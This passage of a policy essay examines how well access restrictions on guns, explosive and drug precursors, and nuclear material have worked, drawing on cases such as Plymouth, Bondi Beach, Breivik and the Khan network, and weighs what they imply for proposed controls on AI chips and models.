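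The accuracy of such a check is also very hard to measure. The police never learn which of the people they refused would have attacked, and they see too few attacks by licence holders to tell whether the check catches 90% of dangerous people or 50%. AI developers who check their users' identities and purposes have the same difficulty.

Vetting works better against more common dangers. If 10,000 of the million applicants would otherwise commit an ordinary gun crime, the same check would stop 9,000 of them and wrongly refuse 9,900 other people, so nearly half of the refusals would be correct. Ordinary violence is also more likely to leave a record. For example, a court has already singled out anyone under a domestic violence restraining order, so the police don't have to search for them among a million people. Napoletano reports that RAND found moderate evidence that fewer people kill their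 partners where the law bars anyone under such an order from having a gun, and stronger evidence where the law also makes them hand in the guns they already own.

### Plymouth

On 12 August 2021, Jake Davison, 22, shot his mother dead at their home in Plymouth, in south-west England. He then went outside and shot six strangers, killing four of them, including a three-year-old girl.

The Keyham gunman held his shotgun legally. He applied for a certificate in July 2017, and Devon and Cornwall Police issued it the following January, according to the Strathspey Herald's *Image released of shotgun used in Keyham shootings*. The police took away the gun and the certificate in 2020, after he assaulted two teenagers in a park, and returned both a few weeks before the killings.

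The police had evidence that Davison might be dangerous when he applied for a certificate. The coroner, Ian Arrow (2023), set out the inquest jury's findings in a report titled with the names of the five victims. The police knew of assaults at school and had intelligence suggesting that Davison had been involved in other violence. They had no substantive reply from his doctor and took this to mean that he had no relevant medical condition. Home Office guidance said that a manager should decide high-risk cases, but staff did not refer his case to the manager in 2017 or when they reviewed it after the later assaults. The jury found that the licensing unit had a "seriously unsafe culture" of granting certificates by default and returning them after a review.

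Few applicants intend harm, which may help to explain such a culture. An officer who approves almost everyone will almost always be right. A harmless applicant who is refused may appeal, whereas approving a dangerous one usually has no visible consequence for years, if ever. Staff can become careless without noticing, and then miss even applicants whose records plainly show that they are dangerous.

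Training might have countered this. After a gunman murdered children at a school in Dunblane in 1996, an official inquiry recommended as much training as practicable for the officers who assess applicants. Police inspectors raised the matter again in 2002 and in 2015, when they warned that another tragedy was highly likely without change. When the police gave Davison his gun back, Britain still had no nationally accredited training for the job. The coroner also worried that licensing did not cover its costs and that the units might therefore lack staff, according to 3PB's *Wide-ranging Prevention of Future Death Reports issued following the Plymouth Shootings Inquests*.

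### Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, Sajid Akram and his son Naveed attacked Jewish people at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15. Sajid legally owned six guns, and the two men used some of them in the attack. He had obtained his gun licence in 2023, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *There is Broad Social and Political Agreement on the Need to Reform NSW Firearms Laws* (2025). The Nightly's *Bondi shooting* (2025) reported that he belonged to a gun club and gave recreational hunting as his reason for the licence, although he lived in the suburbs.

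Akram was an approved insider, like a trusted scientist who misuses a laboratory's pathogens. His son Naveed could get at the guns without being approved. The news agency AAP reported that police had investigated Naveed for terrorism offences and that he lived in the house where the guns were kept. A licensing check covers the applicant, but other people in the home may be able to reach the guns. Storage rules are meant to prevent this, but they cannot when the licence holder is willing to share.

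The 1996 ban did not cover the attackers' guns. Roland Browne of Gun Control Australia told a parliamentary inquiry that they were lawful types that a shooter can reload rapidly, The Point (2026) reported. The ban may therefore have kept deadlier weapons out of the attackers' hands, but they still killed 15 people with legal types of gun.

New South Wales changed its law within weeks. It limited most owners to four guns, and farmers and other primary producers to ten. It also reserved several types of fast-reloading gun for primary producers and required every licence holder to belong to a gun club, according to the NSW Government's *Tighter gun laws, reforms to bolster community safety pass NSW Parliament* (2025). The state cut licence terms from five years to two, strengthened background checks, and ended applicants' right to challenge police decisions at a tribunal so that police could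 rely on secret intelligence. A second set of changes took effect on 1 July 2026, and the government announced that a buyback would start on 2 November.

Some of these measures would have made little difference at Bondi. Akram already belonged to a gun club, and a limit of four guns would have left him with enough, since video of the attack shows the two men using at least three. The limit on quick-reloading guns is more promising because it would reduce the harm done by a licence holder the police had wrongly trusted. The two-year term might also have helped, because a licence issued in 2023 would probably have come up for renewal before the attack. That would have given the police another chance to notice the son, provided they looked at the whole household.

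The rules also have to hold across the country, because Australia has no internal border checks to stop people from moving guns between states. The Prime Minister said that "gun laws are only as strong as the weakest state" in a statement that asked every state and territory to legislate by July 2026. Chapman points out that Australia still lacks a working national gun register, 30 years after Port Arthur.

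### The killing of Shinzo Abe

Japan has some of the strictest gun laws in the world, and shootings there are extremely rare. On 8 July 2022, Tetsuya Yamagami used a gun he had made himself to kill Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister, at a campaign event in Nara. Yamagami blamed the Unification Church for ruining his family and believed that Abe had supported the church.

Yamagami never applied for a gun license, so no licensing office could have refused him. Licensing controls guns that people buy, and it depends on homemade guns being too difficult to make or too poor in quality to be worth the trouble, as they are for most people. Yamagami was prepared to spend months on his plan, so he is much closer to Amodei's patient attacker than to someone in a passing crisis.

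Whether a homemade gun can substitute for a manufactured one depends on what the attacker wants. The homemade gun used in Japan was good enough to kill one man at close range, but it would have been much worse for killing many people than the guns used at Port Arthur. Japan's laws may therefore have limited the harm even though they failed to prevent the attack. Nobody knows how many other people in Japan wanted a gun for a similar purpose and gave up because they could not buy one.

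## Chemicals used to make explosives and methamphetamine

Relatively few shops sell guns, and officials know which ones they are. Precursors, the chemicals used to make explosives or illegal drugs, are harder to control because many are ordinary products. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertilizer, and people with colds once bought pseudoephedrine over the counter.

Shops, pharmacies, farm suppliers and websites sell these chemicals to millions of customers, nearly all of them honest. The success of a restriction therefore depends heavily on how many sellers follow it, since a bomber may need only one seller who does not check.

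### Who may buy in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is the main European law on explosives, and it divides precursors into two groups. Members of the public may not buy, import, own or use chemicals in the first group above a set strength. They may buy chemicals in the second group freely, but sellers have to report suspicious purchases from either group. A member of the public means anyone acting outside their trade, business or profession, so a chemistry teacher cannot buy a restricted chemical for experiments at home.

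The limits on strength place little burden on honest buyers. Lawmakers set them partly by asking whether a weaker product would still do its ordinary job but be much less useful to a bomb-maker. Where it would, customers lose very little, just as British households lost nothing when their gas became safer.

The European Union also lets each country license members of the public to buy some restricted chemicals, up to a second, higher limit. Officials apply tests much like those for a gun licence. They consider why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker or different product would do, how he will store it, and whether he has a criminal record anywhere in the EU. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt his purpose. A licence lasts at most three years, and the seller checks it at every sale and records on it how much the customer bought. According to the European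 Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025), 16 of the 27 member states have a ban and eight run a licensing system. Norway, which follows the same rules, also has a ban.

Sellers check customers who need the chemicals for work. They ask for proof of identity, the firm's name and registration number, and the intended use, then judge whether that use fits the customer's trade. If the customer's orders stay much the same, the seller need not ask again for a year. Sellers do not check criminal records, so someone who claims to run a business does not face the official background check that a hobbyist must pass to buy a strong chemical.

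### The Norwegian farm

Anders Behring Breivik exploited the trust suppliers place in businesses. On 22 July 2011 he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and then shot dead 69 more on the island of Utøya. He had registered a farming company and rented a farm, so he looked like any other farmer when he ordered fertiliser.

The EU adopted its first regulation on explosives precursors in 2013, two years after Breivik's attack. The current rules might not have stopped him either. They treat part-time farmers as professional users however little land they have, which is fair to the many real farmers with small plots. Breivik could have supplied a company name, a registration number and a use consistent with farming.

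Sellers must also watch for suspicious behaviour. The regulation's examples include customers who cannot plausibly explain what a chemical is for, want unusual amounts, refuse to prove who they are or insist on paying large sums in cash. These signs help sellers spot badly prepared buyers, but Breivik had prepared for a long time.

Sajid Akram, the Bondi attacker, had to pass a police background check, whereas Breivik only had to appear to be a farmer. Checking buyers' occupations is useful against people with no plausible reason to buy, but an attacker with enough time and money can take up a suitable occupation. Companies that screen DNA orders must similarly judge whether a customer is a real laboratory.

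### What the European rules achieved

The first regulation took effect in September 2014. A 2017 review, summarised by the European Parliament, found that it had reduced the amount of precursors on the market without causing suppliers significant losses. The review also found that sellers were reporting more suspicious purchases. A 2018 European Commission impact assessment also found that police in some countries had seen far fewer cases involving precursors.

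The same assessment describes serious failures. Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. In several cases police investigated, attackers had obtained regulated chemicals legally, or at least without stealing them. Some buyers had falsely claimed to need them for work, and others had used online shops, where controls were weaker.

Coverage was uneven even among countries that followed the same law. The 2013 regulation let each government choose between a ban, a licence and a register of purchases. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) says registration did not deter criminals, and mentions reports of criminals looking for chemicals in the more lenient countries. As with guns in Australia, strict rules in one state gave little protection when people could buy in a laxer one. The 2019 regulation stopped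 governments from using a register instead of a licence and extended the duty to report suspicious purchases to online marketplaces.

Deaths from terrorist bombings in the EU rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, just after the first regulation took effect, but this does not show that the regulation failed. Islamic State was organising and encouraging attacks in Europe in those years, so more people wanted to carry them out. The fall in police cases is just as hard to interpret, since it could reflect fewer plots or less police attention as well as better controls. Nobody has an estimate of what would have happened in Europe without the regulation to compare with either trend.

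Better evidence may come from the European Commission's evaluation of the 2019 regulation, for which it consulted the public between March and June 2025. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, the Commission confirms that it is reviewing the law. The new version might also cover other dangerous chemicals that people could misuse in attacks, according to a copy of the Commission's plan on Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law.

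The agenda also notes that terrorists have turned to simpler means, such as knives and vehicles. Some may have switched because they could not make a bomb, though others probably never tried. An attacker with a knife will usually kill fewer people than one with a bomb, so a restriction that pushed attackers towards knives would still save lives, but one that pushed them towards vehicles might not.

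### The unfinished rule in the United States

The United States has been trying to control ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser and explosives precursor, since a bomber used it to destroy a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. The first idea was to make the product safe, as the gas industry had done in Britain. A spokeswoman for the Fertilizer Institute said in MPR News' *U.S. wants ammonium nitrate regulations to fight terrorists* (2011) that researchers had studied whether they could make the fertiliser incapable of exploding, but they could not. The industry and the federal government relied instead on a voluntary programme for reporting thefts and suspicious behaviour, but by 2011 the industry was calling for regulation.

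Congress had already ordered the government to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, in a spending act for 2008. In August 2011 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a system in which every buyer and seller would apply for a registration number. The government would check applicants against its list of known and suspected terrorists, and sellers would refuse anyone without both a number and photo identification. CISA's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a page by the federal agency now responsible, still described the system as a proposal in September 2025.

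The American plan would cover farmers and other businesses as well as private buyers, so it would be stricter than the European rules on purchases like Breivik's. But a watchlist contains only people the authorities already suspect, so a man with no known links to terrorism would still get his number, and sellers might then trust him more than they should.

A separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, required sites with dangerous chemicals to protect them against theft and attack. It lapsed on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but a motion to consider the bill was blocked in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

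CISA can no longer inspect sites under the programme, make them report which chemicals they hold or enforce their security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Checks for links to terrorism also stopped, Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) reported. Writing as the agency's head of chemical security, Murray said in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that for the first time in 15 years the country had no regulatory programme of this kind.

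CISA still offers voluntary help, and the trade news service 3E reports that chemical industry associations have pushed for the return of the programme and its inspectors. One possible reason is that a common rule stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

Even when the programme was running, it left a large gap, because guarding a chemical in a warehouse offers little protection if a bomber can order it from a website. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), which the Department of Homeland Security requested, traced precursors from manufacture or import to the factories, farms and other customers that use them. It put ten chemicals in its highest-priority group, Medical Xpress (2017) reported when the study came out. Retail sales, especially online, were a substantial weakness that federal rules had largely neglected, according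 to *Greater oversight of precursor chemicals at retail level needed* (2017).

The study compared the security benefits of several strategies with their economic and other drawbacks. It made six broad recommendations but offered no quick solution, as the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2017) observed. This is reasonable because many businesses depend on the chemicals and there are few attacks from which to learn what works.

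### Methamphetamine in 1995

Drug precursors provide much better measurements, because a drug market leaves traces in prices, hospitals and police records. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine, at a time when use of the drug was increasing. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next:

| | Change after the action | Time to recover |
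|---|---|---|
| Price | tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90% to 20% | nearly recovered within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines | fell 50% | nearly recovered within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | fell 35% | nearly recovered within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell 50% | nearly recovered within 18 months |

Drug tests of people arrested for any crime also showed a 55% fall in methamphetamine use. Several independent measures changed sharply at the same time, so chance or a change in record-keeping is unlikely to explain the results.

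Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia's conclusion that this was possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success against the supply of a major drug. They attributed the success to the small number of suppliers, and doubted that the government could repeat it with drugs such as cocaine and heroin, whose sources are more scattered. The market therefore recovered even though conditions were close to ideal for covering the sources of supply.

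The temporary effect was worthwhile. If hospital admissions halved at once and then returned steadily to normal over 18 months, the action prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. But it did not substantially reduce property or violent crime, a benefit that many supporters of action against drugs expect.

Later restrictions targeted customers instead of large suppliers. Many states limited sales of over-the-counter medicines that people were using to make methamphetamine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) used differences in when states introduced these limits to estimate their effect, and found that they reduced the number of methamphetamine labs by an estimated 36%.

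Reducing the number of labs does not necessarily reduce the supply of methamphetamine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied the stricter policy of requiring a prescription, using the same synthetic comparison applied to gun laws. They concluded that the requirement can reduce the number of small labs, but found no effect on the drug's price. They think production may move to other states, in which case use would hardly change. Closing labs still does some good for the people who live next to them.

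A more favourable working paper by D'Este, an economist at the University of Warwick, links the limits on medicines to a fall in crime. Its estimates imply that a 10% fall in the number of labs was associated with about 2 to 3% less crime. D'Este suggests that the limits slowed the spread of heavy drug use. His result does not contradict Dobkin and Nicosia's, because lasting limits could affect crime differently from a brief interruption in supply. Given the two findings, it is unsafe to say that controlling precursors never reduces crime.

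### Why a market adapts faster than a lone attacker

The producers' situation helps explain why the recovery in 1995 was so fast. When the price tripled, anyone who could still make methamphetamine stood to earn far more, so the restriction created a reward for getting round it. Many producers could look for new suppliers at the same time, and only some had to succeed. A producer who made an expensive mistake could recover the money on the next batch.

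European regulators now face producers who modify the chemicals themselves. Bąkowski (2026) explains in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* that EU law controls precursors by listing them one at a time, and that this approach has struggled to keep up with changes in the drug market. The European Commission reports a rapid increase in "designer precursors", which are closely related to the listed chemicals but have almost no known legitimate use. The EU's drugs agency first assessed such chemicals in 2025. The controls that followed, on nine more precursors, applied from 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). By comparison, the price of methamphetamine in the United States had taken only four months to come back down.

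A proposal from December 2025 would ban designer precursors as a class, with exceptions for research. It would also require online marketplaces to check that sellers are authorised before their listings appear. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the proposal by 85 votes to four in November 2026, according to *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Such a ban is much easier to justify than a ban on fertiliser because designer precursors have hardly any legitimate buyers. Regulators could also act without first identifying each new chemical, though they may still argue with producers about which chemicals the ban covers.

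A lone attacker has few of the advantages of a drug producer. He sells nothing, so a failure does not raise the price of his product, and nobody else will profit by solving his problem. He probably knows less chemistry than a professional, has no colleagues to share the work, and may injure himself or alert the police if he makes a mistake. Losing one ingredient could therefore end his plan or delay it for months.

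A would-be attacker is less isolated if he belongs to a movement. The Commission's memorandum says that terrorists have developed new methods partly to get round European restrictions, and its 2026 agenda describes instructions circulating online. One capable member can therefore help many others adapt. An AI model could give the same help to someone who doesn't belong to a movement, as Amodei fears.

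An attacker also needs much less material than the drug market does, and may need to buy it only once, while a drug producer has to restock month after month. If attackers adapt slowly, a restriction is more likely to stop any particular one, but we can't infer from this how many will get through, and a single attacker can kill dozens of people.

### What a report to the police adds

A customer refused by one shop can try another, so the European rules require sellers to report any suspicious purchase or attempted purchase within 24 hours. Sellers must also report significant thefts and disappearances. Every country has a contact point that takes reports day and night. Sellers must keep records of restricted sales for 18 months, because an attack may come long after the purchase.

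A simple model shows how much reporting can matter. Suppose an attacker tries sellers at random until he gets the chemicals or the police find him. The table gives his chance of success.

| Share of sellers who would refuse him | If nobody reports him | If one refusal in five leads police to him | If every refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 95% | 100% | 21% | 5% |
| 99% | 100% | 5% | 1% |

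Without reports, even 99% coverage only delays a persistent attacker. Reports make each attempt risky, and high coverage means he must take that risk many times. Reports help much less where half the sellers are lax, because he will often succeed before anyone refuses him. The model overestimates the chance of stopping attackers who already know a lax seller, and it does not apply to someone like Breivik, whom sellers had little reason to refuse. It underestimates the chance of stopping people who give up after one refusal, as some do when they act on impulse.

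In 2015 a German shop reported a suspicious purchase of precursors, and the Commission's impact assessment credits that report with helping police prevent an attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. The assessment mentions several other cases without details. In such cases the restriction helps reveal intent as well as limit ability, because someone who plans in secret may still have to buy from a shopkeeper, who can report a suspicious request.

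Most reports will nevertheless concern harmless people, for the same reason that most refused gun applicants would be harmless. A mistaken report usually harms an honest customer less than a mistaken refusal, because police can make a few enquiries and drop the matter. But it gives the authorities his identity and details of his purchases, which the regulation itself describes as an interference with private life. Mistaken reports also take up police time, and too many weak reports could cause police to miss the one that matters.

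Reporting takes effort and may offend a good customer, so sellers have reasons to stay silent. The impact assessment found that the level of reporting varied significantly between EU countries under the first regulation. The 2019 law tries to correct this by requiring sellers to train their staff, and by requiring governments to inspect sellers and run a yearly awareness campaign for each trade that handles the chemicals. Shop assistants have to remember their training when an unusual customer comes in, even though almost none of them will ever meet a bomber.

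## Nuclear material as a scarce physical ingredient

Every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Hardly anyone can make these materials or has a legitimate need for them, whereas fertiliser is hard to keep from bombers because farmers everywhere buy it. Bostrom removed this bottleneck in his story by imagining a nuclear weapon made from glass, metal and a battery. Nuclear material is the real case that best fits the argument for restricting access, and people who want to restrict AI often cite it.

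### Why the material is hard to get

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, a typical power reactor uses uranium enriched to between 3.5% and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is usually at 90% or more. Thieves who stole ordinary reactor fuel would therefore need to process it much further before they could make a bomb. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes that processing as beyond the resources of all but a few states.

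Plutonium barely exists in nature. A country has to produce it in a reactor and then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

Both routes need expensive industrial plants that employ hundreds of people and are difficult to hide. The material is also easier to track than most dangerous things, because inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment. Each new bomb needs more of it, so a single theft can supply only a limited number of bombs.

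### How governments control it

The controls rest on a political bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them for the time being. The other members promised never to acquire any. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, nearly every country in the world (Lederer, 2026, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*).

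Members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors take measurements and compare them with the country's records. They also leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. An IAEA (2026) report on Iran lists the information the agency's board wants about the country's uranium, including its locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels.

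Regular inspections can miss a weapons programme that a country hides. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member with regular inspections, had run one in secret. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places, but each country can still decide whether to sign it.

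Inspections are meant to catch governments that cheat, while guards, locks and escorts protect nuclear material from thieves. An international convention sets minimum standards for this protection, but material is still vulnerable during transport. Nearly 70% of reported thefts of radioactive material in the past decade happened during authorised shipments, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Most of what people steal, though, is industrial or medical equipment that could never produce a nuclear explosion.

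In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main suppliers of nuclear technology formed a group to agree on what they would sell and on what terms. Its members now require licenses to export enrichment equipment and many dual-use goods, such as high-precision machine tools.

The most lasting measure is to stop using the material. Many research reactors once ran on highly enriched uranium, some at universities with little security. Since 1978 the United States has helped operators convert to low-enriched fuel, and about a hundred reactors have now converted or closed. The replacement fuel does much the same job with far less danger, as the new gas did in British homes. This progress could reverse. The Union of Concerned Scientists warns that a more concentrated fuel planned for some new reactors may be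 usable in a weapon, even though it officially counts as low-enriched.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, secretly began the Nth Country Experiment to test how much protection secrecy gave. It asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Two physicists started the work, a third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966.

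They had a credible design by 1967, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which published the declassified records. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the laboratory, told them the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

Three people could produce the design, but the imaginary country still had no plutonium and would have needed a new industry to make it. The experiment's report identified plutonium production as the main expense and estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million to build, in dollars of the time, and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred.

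This is good evidence that controlling material mattered more than controlling knowledge. The United States had guarded its weapon designs since the 1940s. A few beginners still produced a workable design in about three years, but they had no similarly quick way to obtain the plutonium for it.

The experiment makes the knowledge look easier to acquire than it was. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use the laboratory's computers, and they never had to build anything. Making a weapon takes practical skills that people learn from experienced colleagues and that a document can't fully convey. The US government still withholds most of the report. This secrecy is a sensible extra obstacle, but the experiment showed that it could not be the main one.

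### What the trafficking figures can show

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. The totals for 1993 to 2025 come from Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) and Nuclear News:

| | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use likely or confirmed | 359 | 8% |
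| Motive unclear | 1,120 | 24% |
| Trafficking or malicious use unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |
| Total | 4,626 | 100% |

Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and little of that was usable in weapons. In an earlier count covering 1993 to 2018, the IAEA (2019) listed 12 confirmed trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material have involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994.

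Countries reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reporting of older incidents. The IAEA (2025) considered only three of the 2024 incidents likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use.

Reporting to the database is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything in 2025. A country that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may have failed to notice them. Nobody knows how many sales have succeeded. Most of the known traffickers were opportunists with little skill, but skilled traffickers are less likely to get caught, so the database may understate how skilled traffickers are.

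The long gap since 1994 is still informative. Suppose smugglers had made ten kilogram-sized deals since then. If police caught half of all such deals, the chance of their catching none of the ten would be about one in 1,000. If they caught only one in 20, the chance would be 60%. The gap is therefore strong evidence against a busy trade only if the police are fairly good at catching smugglers, and the figures don't show what share of deals they catch.

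### The Khan network and the countries that built weapons

In the 1970s, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took designs and supplier names back to Pakistan and led its enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. From the late 1980s, Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology abroad, first to Iran and later to Libya and North Korea, using companies and middlemen in several countries. In 2003, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following year.

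Khan was an approved insider whose job in the Netherlands gave him access to the technology. His network mainly sold the means of making nuclear material rather than the material itself. It got around export controls by buying parts from many firms, some of which did not know what the parts were for. Restricting access to a scarce ingredient therefore works only as well as the controls on the equipment that makes it.

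But his customers still had to make the equipment work. Libya bought centrifuges and a weapon design, but was still far from having a bomb when it gave up its programme in December 2003. Iran took about two decades to go from its first purchases to industrial-scale enrichment. The controls had let a lot through, but they slowed both programmes enough for other governments to discover them and respond.

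Israel, India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa built six weapons, then dismantled them before joining in 1991. A determined government can pay for its own plants to make nuclear material and wait years for the results, so the scarcity of that material constrains a terrorist group much more than a state.

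### A bargain under strain

The treaty lets five members have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, many of whom think the five have not kept their side of the bargain. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) describe the latest dispute in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The conference in New York ended in May without an agreed document, as the previous two had, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on the wording about Iran. Although the five disagreed on much else, they had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The chair also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

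This matters for coverage because inspectors need a country's consent to enter it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, badly damaging its enrichment plants. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA the next month, and Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran doesn't expect cooperation to improve while the situation lasts.

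The bombing reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but the IAEA has not been able to check the uranium Iran already had. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors should normally verify such material every month, and by November they had not done so for 17 months. The agency's director general has said that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. The agency also does not know exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is, and its inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began. A government that refuses inspectors entry can evidently keep even a large industrial plant hidden from them.

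For years inspectors could count Iran's nuclear material precisely, but now they cannot count it at all. Iran blames American threats of further attacks. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling".

### Credit for something that did not happen

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than 60 years later there are nine. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the controls, because Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a careful forecast, and nobody can observe a world without the treaty.

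Many countries also had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan have long had the money and expertise to produce weapons material, and Japan already has a large stock of separated plutonium from its power programme. Lack of ability therefore cannot explain why they have no bomb. American protection is probably at least part of the reason.

Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That may well be right, but the treaty could have prevented much of this spread by reassuring governments that their neighbours were not arming. To that extent, it would have worked by reducing governments' desire for nuclear weapons, which the argument for restricting access assumes we cannot rely on.

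The case for the controls is stronger with terrorists, who do not care about treaties. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, took an interest in nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. It eventually used a much less destructive substitute, a nerve agent that killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Robert Selden, one of the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, later said that a terrorist group could certainly make a nuclear weapon if it had enough technical skill and "a lot of resources". No terrorist group has done so, and the most likely reason is that the material is hard to get.

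### Uranium and AI chips

AI companies train their most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, and some researchers want governments to control these chips much as they control enriched uranium. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would track new chips from the factory, locate existing ones and inspect how their owners use them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The plan's main purpose is to stop anyone from building an AI much smarter than humans, but governments could use the same tracking to limit who develops models that are dangerous in other ways.

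The best argument for the comparison is that the chips are physical objects and hard to make. Few companies can produce them, so inspectors could track them from the start of the supply chain. A large training run needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity, which makes a big data centre rather like an enrichment plant.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the comparison between AI and nuclear material. They argue that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to do without. AI has no such physical bottleneck, the main techniques are well known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure, but doubt that these controls can keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

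They go a little too far in denying that there is any physical bottleneck, since chips are one for now. But this bottleneck is easing, because the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls as algorithms improve, whereas physics sets a minimum for the material in a bomb. Even if better algorithms only halved the number of chips each year, a model that takes 16,000 chips today would take about 16 after ten years, few enough for anyone to keep unmonitored under the proposed agreement. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. That would mean controlling knowledge, and a few young physicists got past that part of nuclear security in three years.

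Chips also differ from nuclear material because every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while a developer needs thousands of chips only to train a model. People with a copy can then run it on far fewer. Controls on chips can therefore slow a company or government that wants to build a powerful model, but they do very little to stop Amodei's disturbed loner, who only needs to use a model that someone else has trained.

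Controls on advanced chips would also burden legitimate users more than nuclear controls do. Few people outside governments and reactor operators have ever needed highly enriched uranium, while businesses and universities everywhere use advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They add that the nuclear regime, once built, did not need rebuilding every few years, as one for AI would. The cases of Iraq and Iran suggest that it has needed more rebuilding than Kapoor and Narayanan allow, which strengthens their point about how much effort such controls take.

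The two sides disagree less about how much time a partial restriction would gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped developing more advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and conclude that a halt must cover every country. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should use the few months to improve defences for hospitals, power grids and other exposed systems. Nuclear controls gave the world about 20 years to respond to Iran's enrichment programme, and even that was not long enough to resolve the issue.

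## Pathogens and synthetic DNA

Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a laboratory could lose a trace of one and still have as much as it started with. Many pathogens also occur in nature, and biologists can now build some viruses from published genetic information without a sample.

Governments first controlled samples of pathogens. They are now also trying to control synthetic DNA, which companies make to order for researchers in medicine, farming and industry.

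### Who may keep a dangerous pathogen

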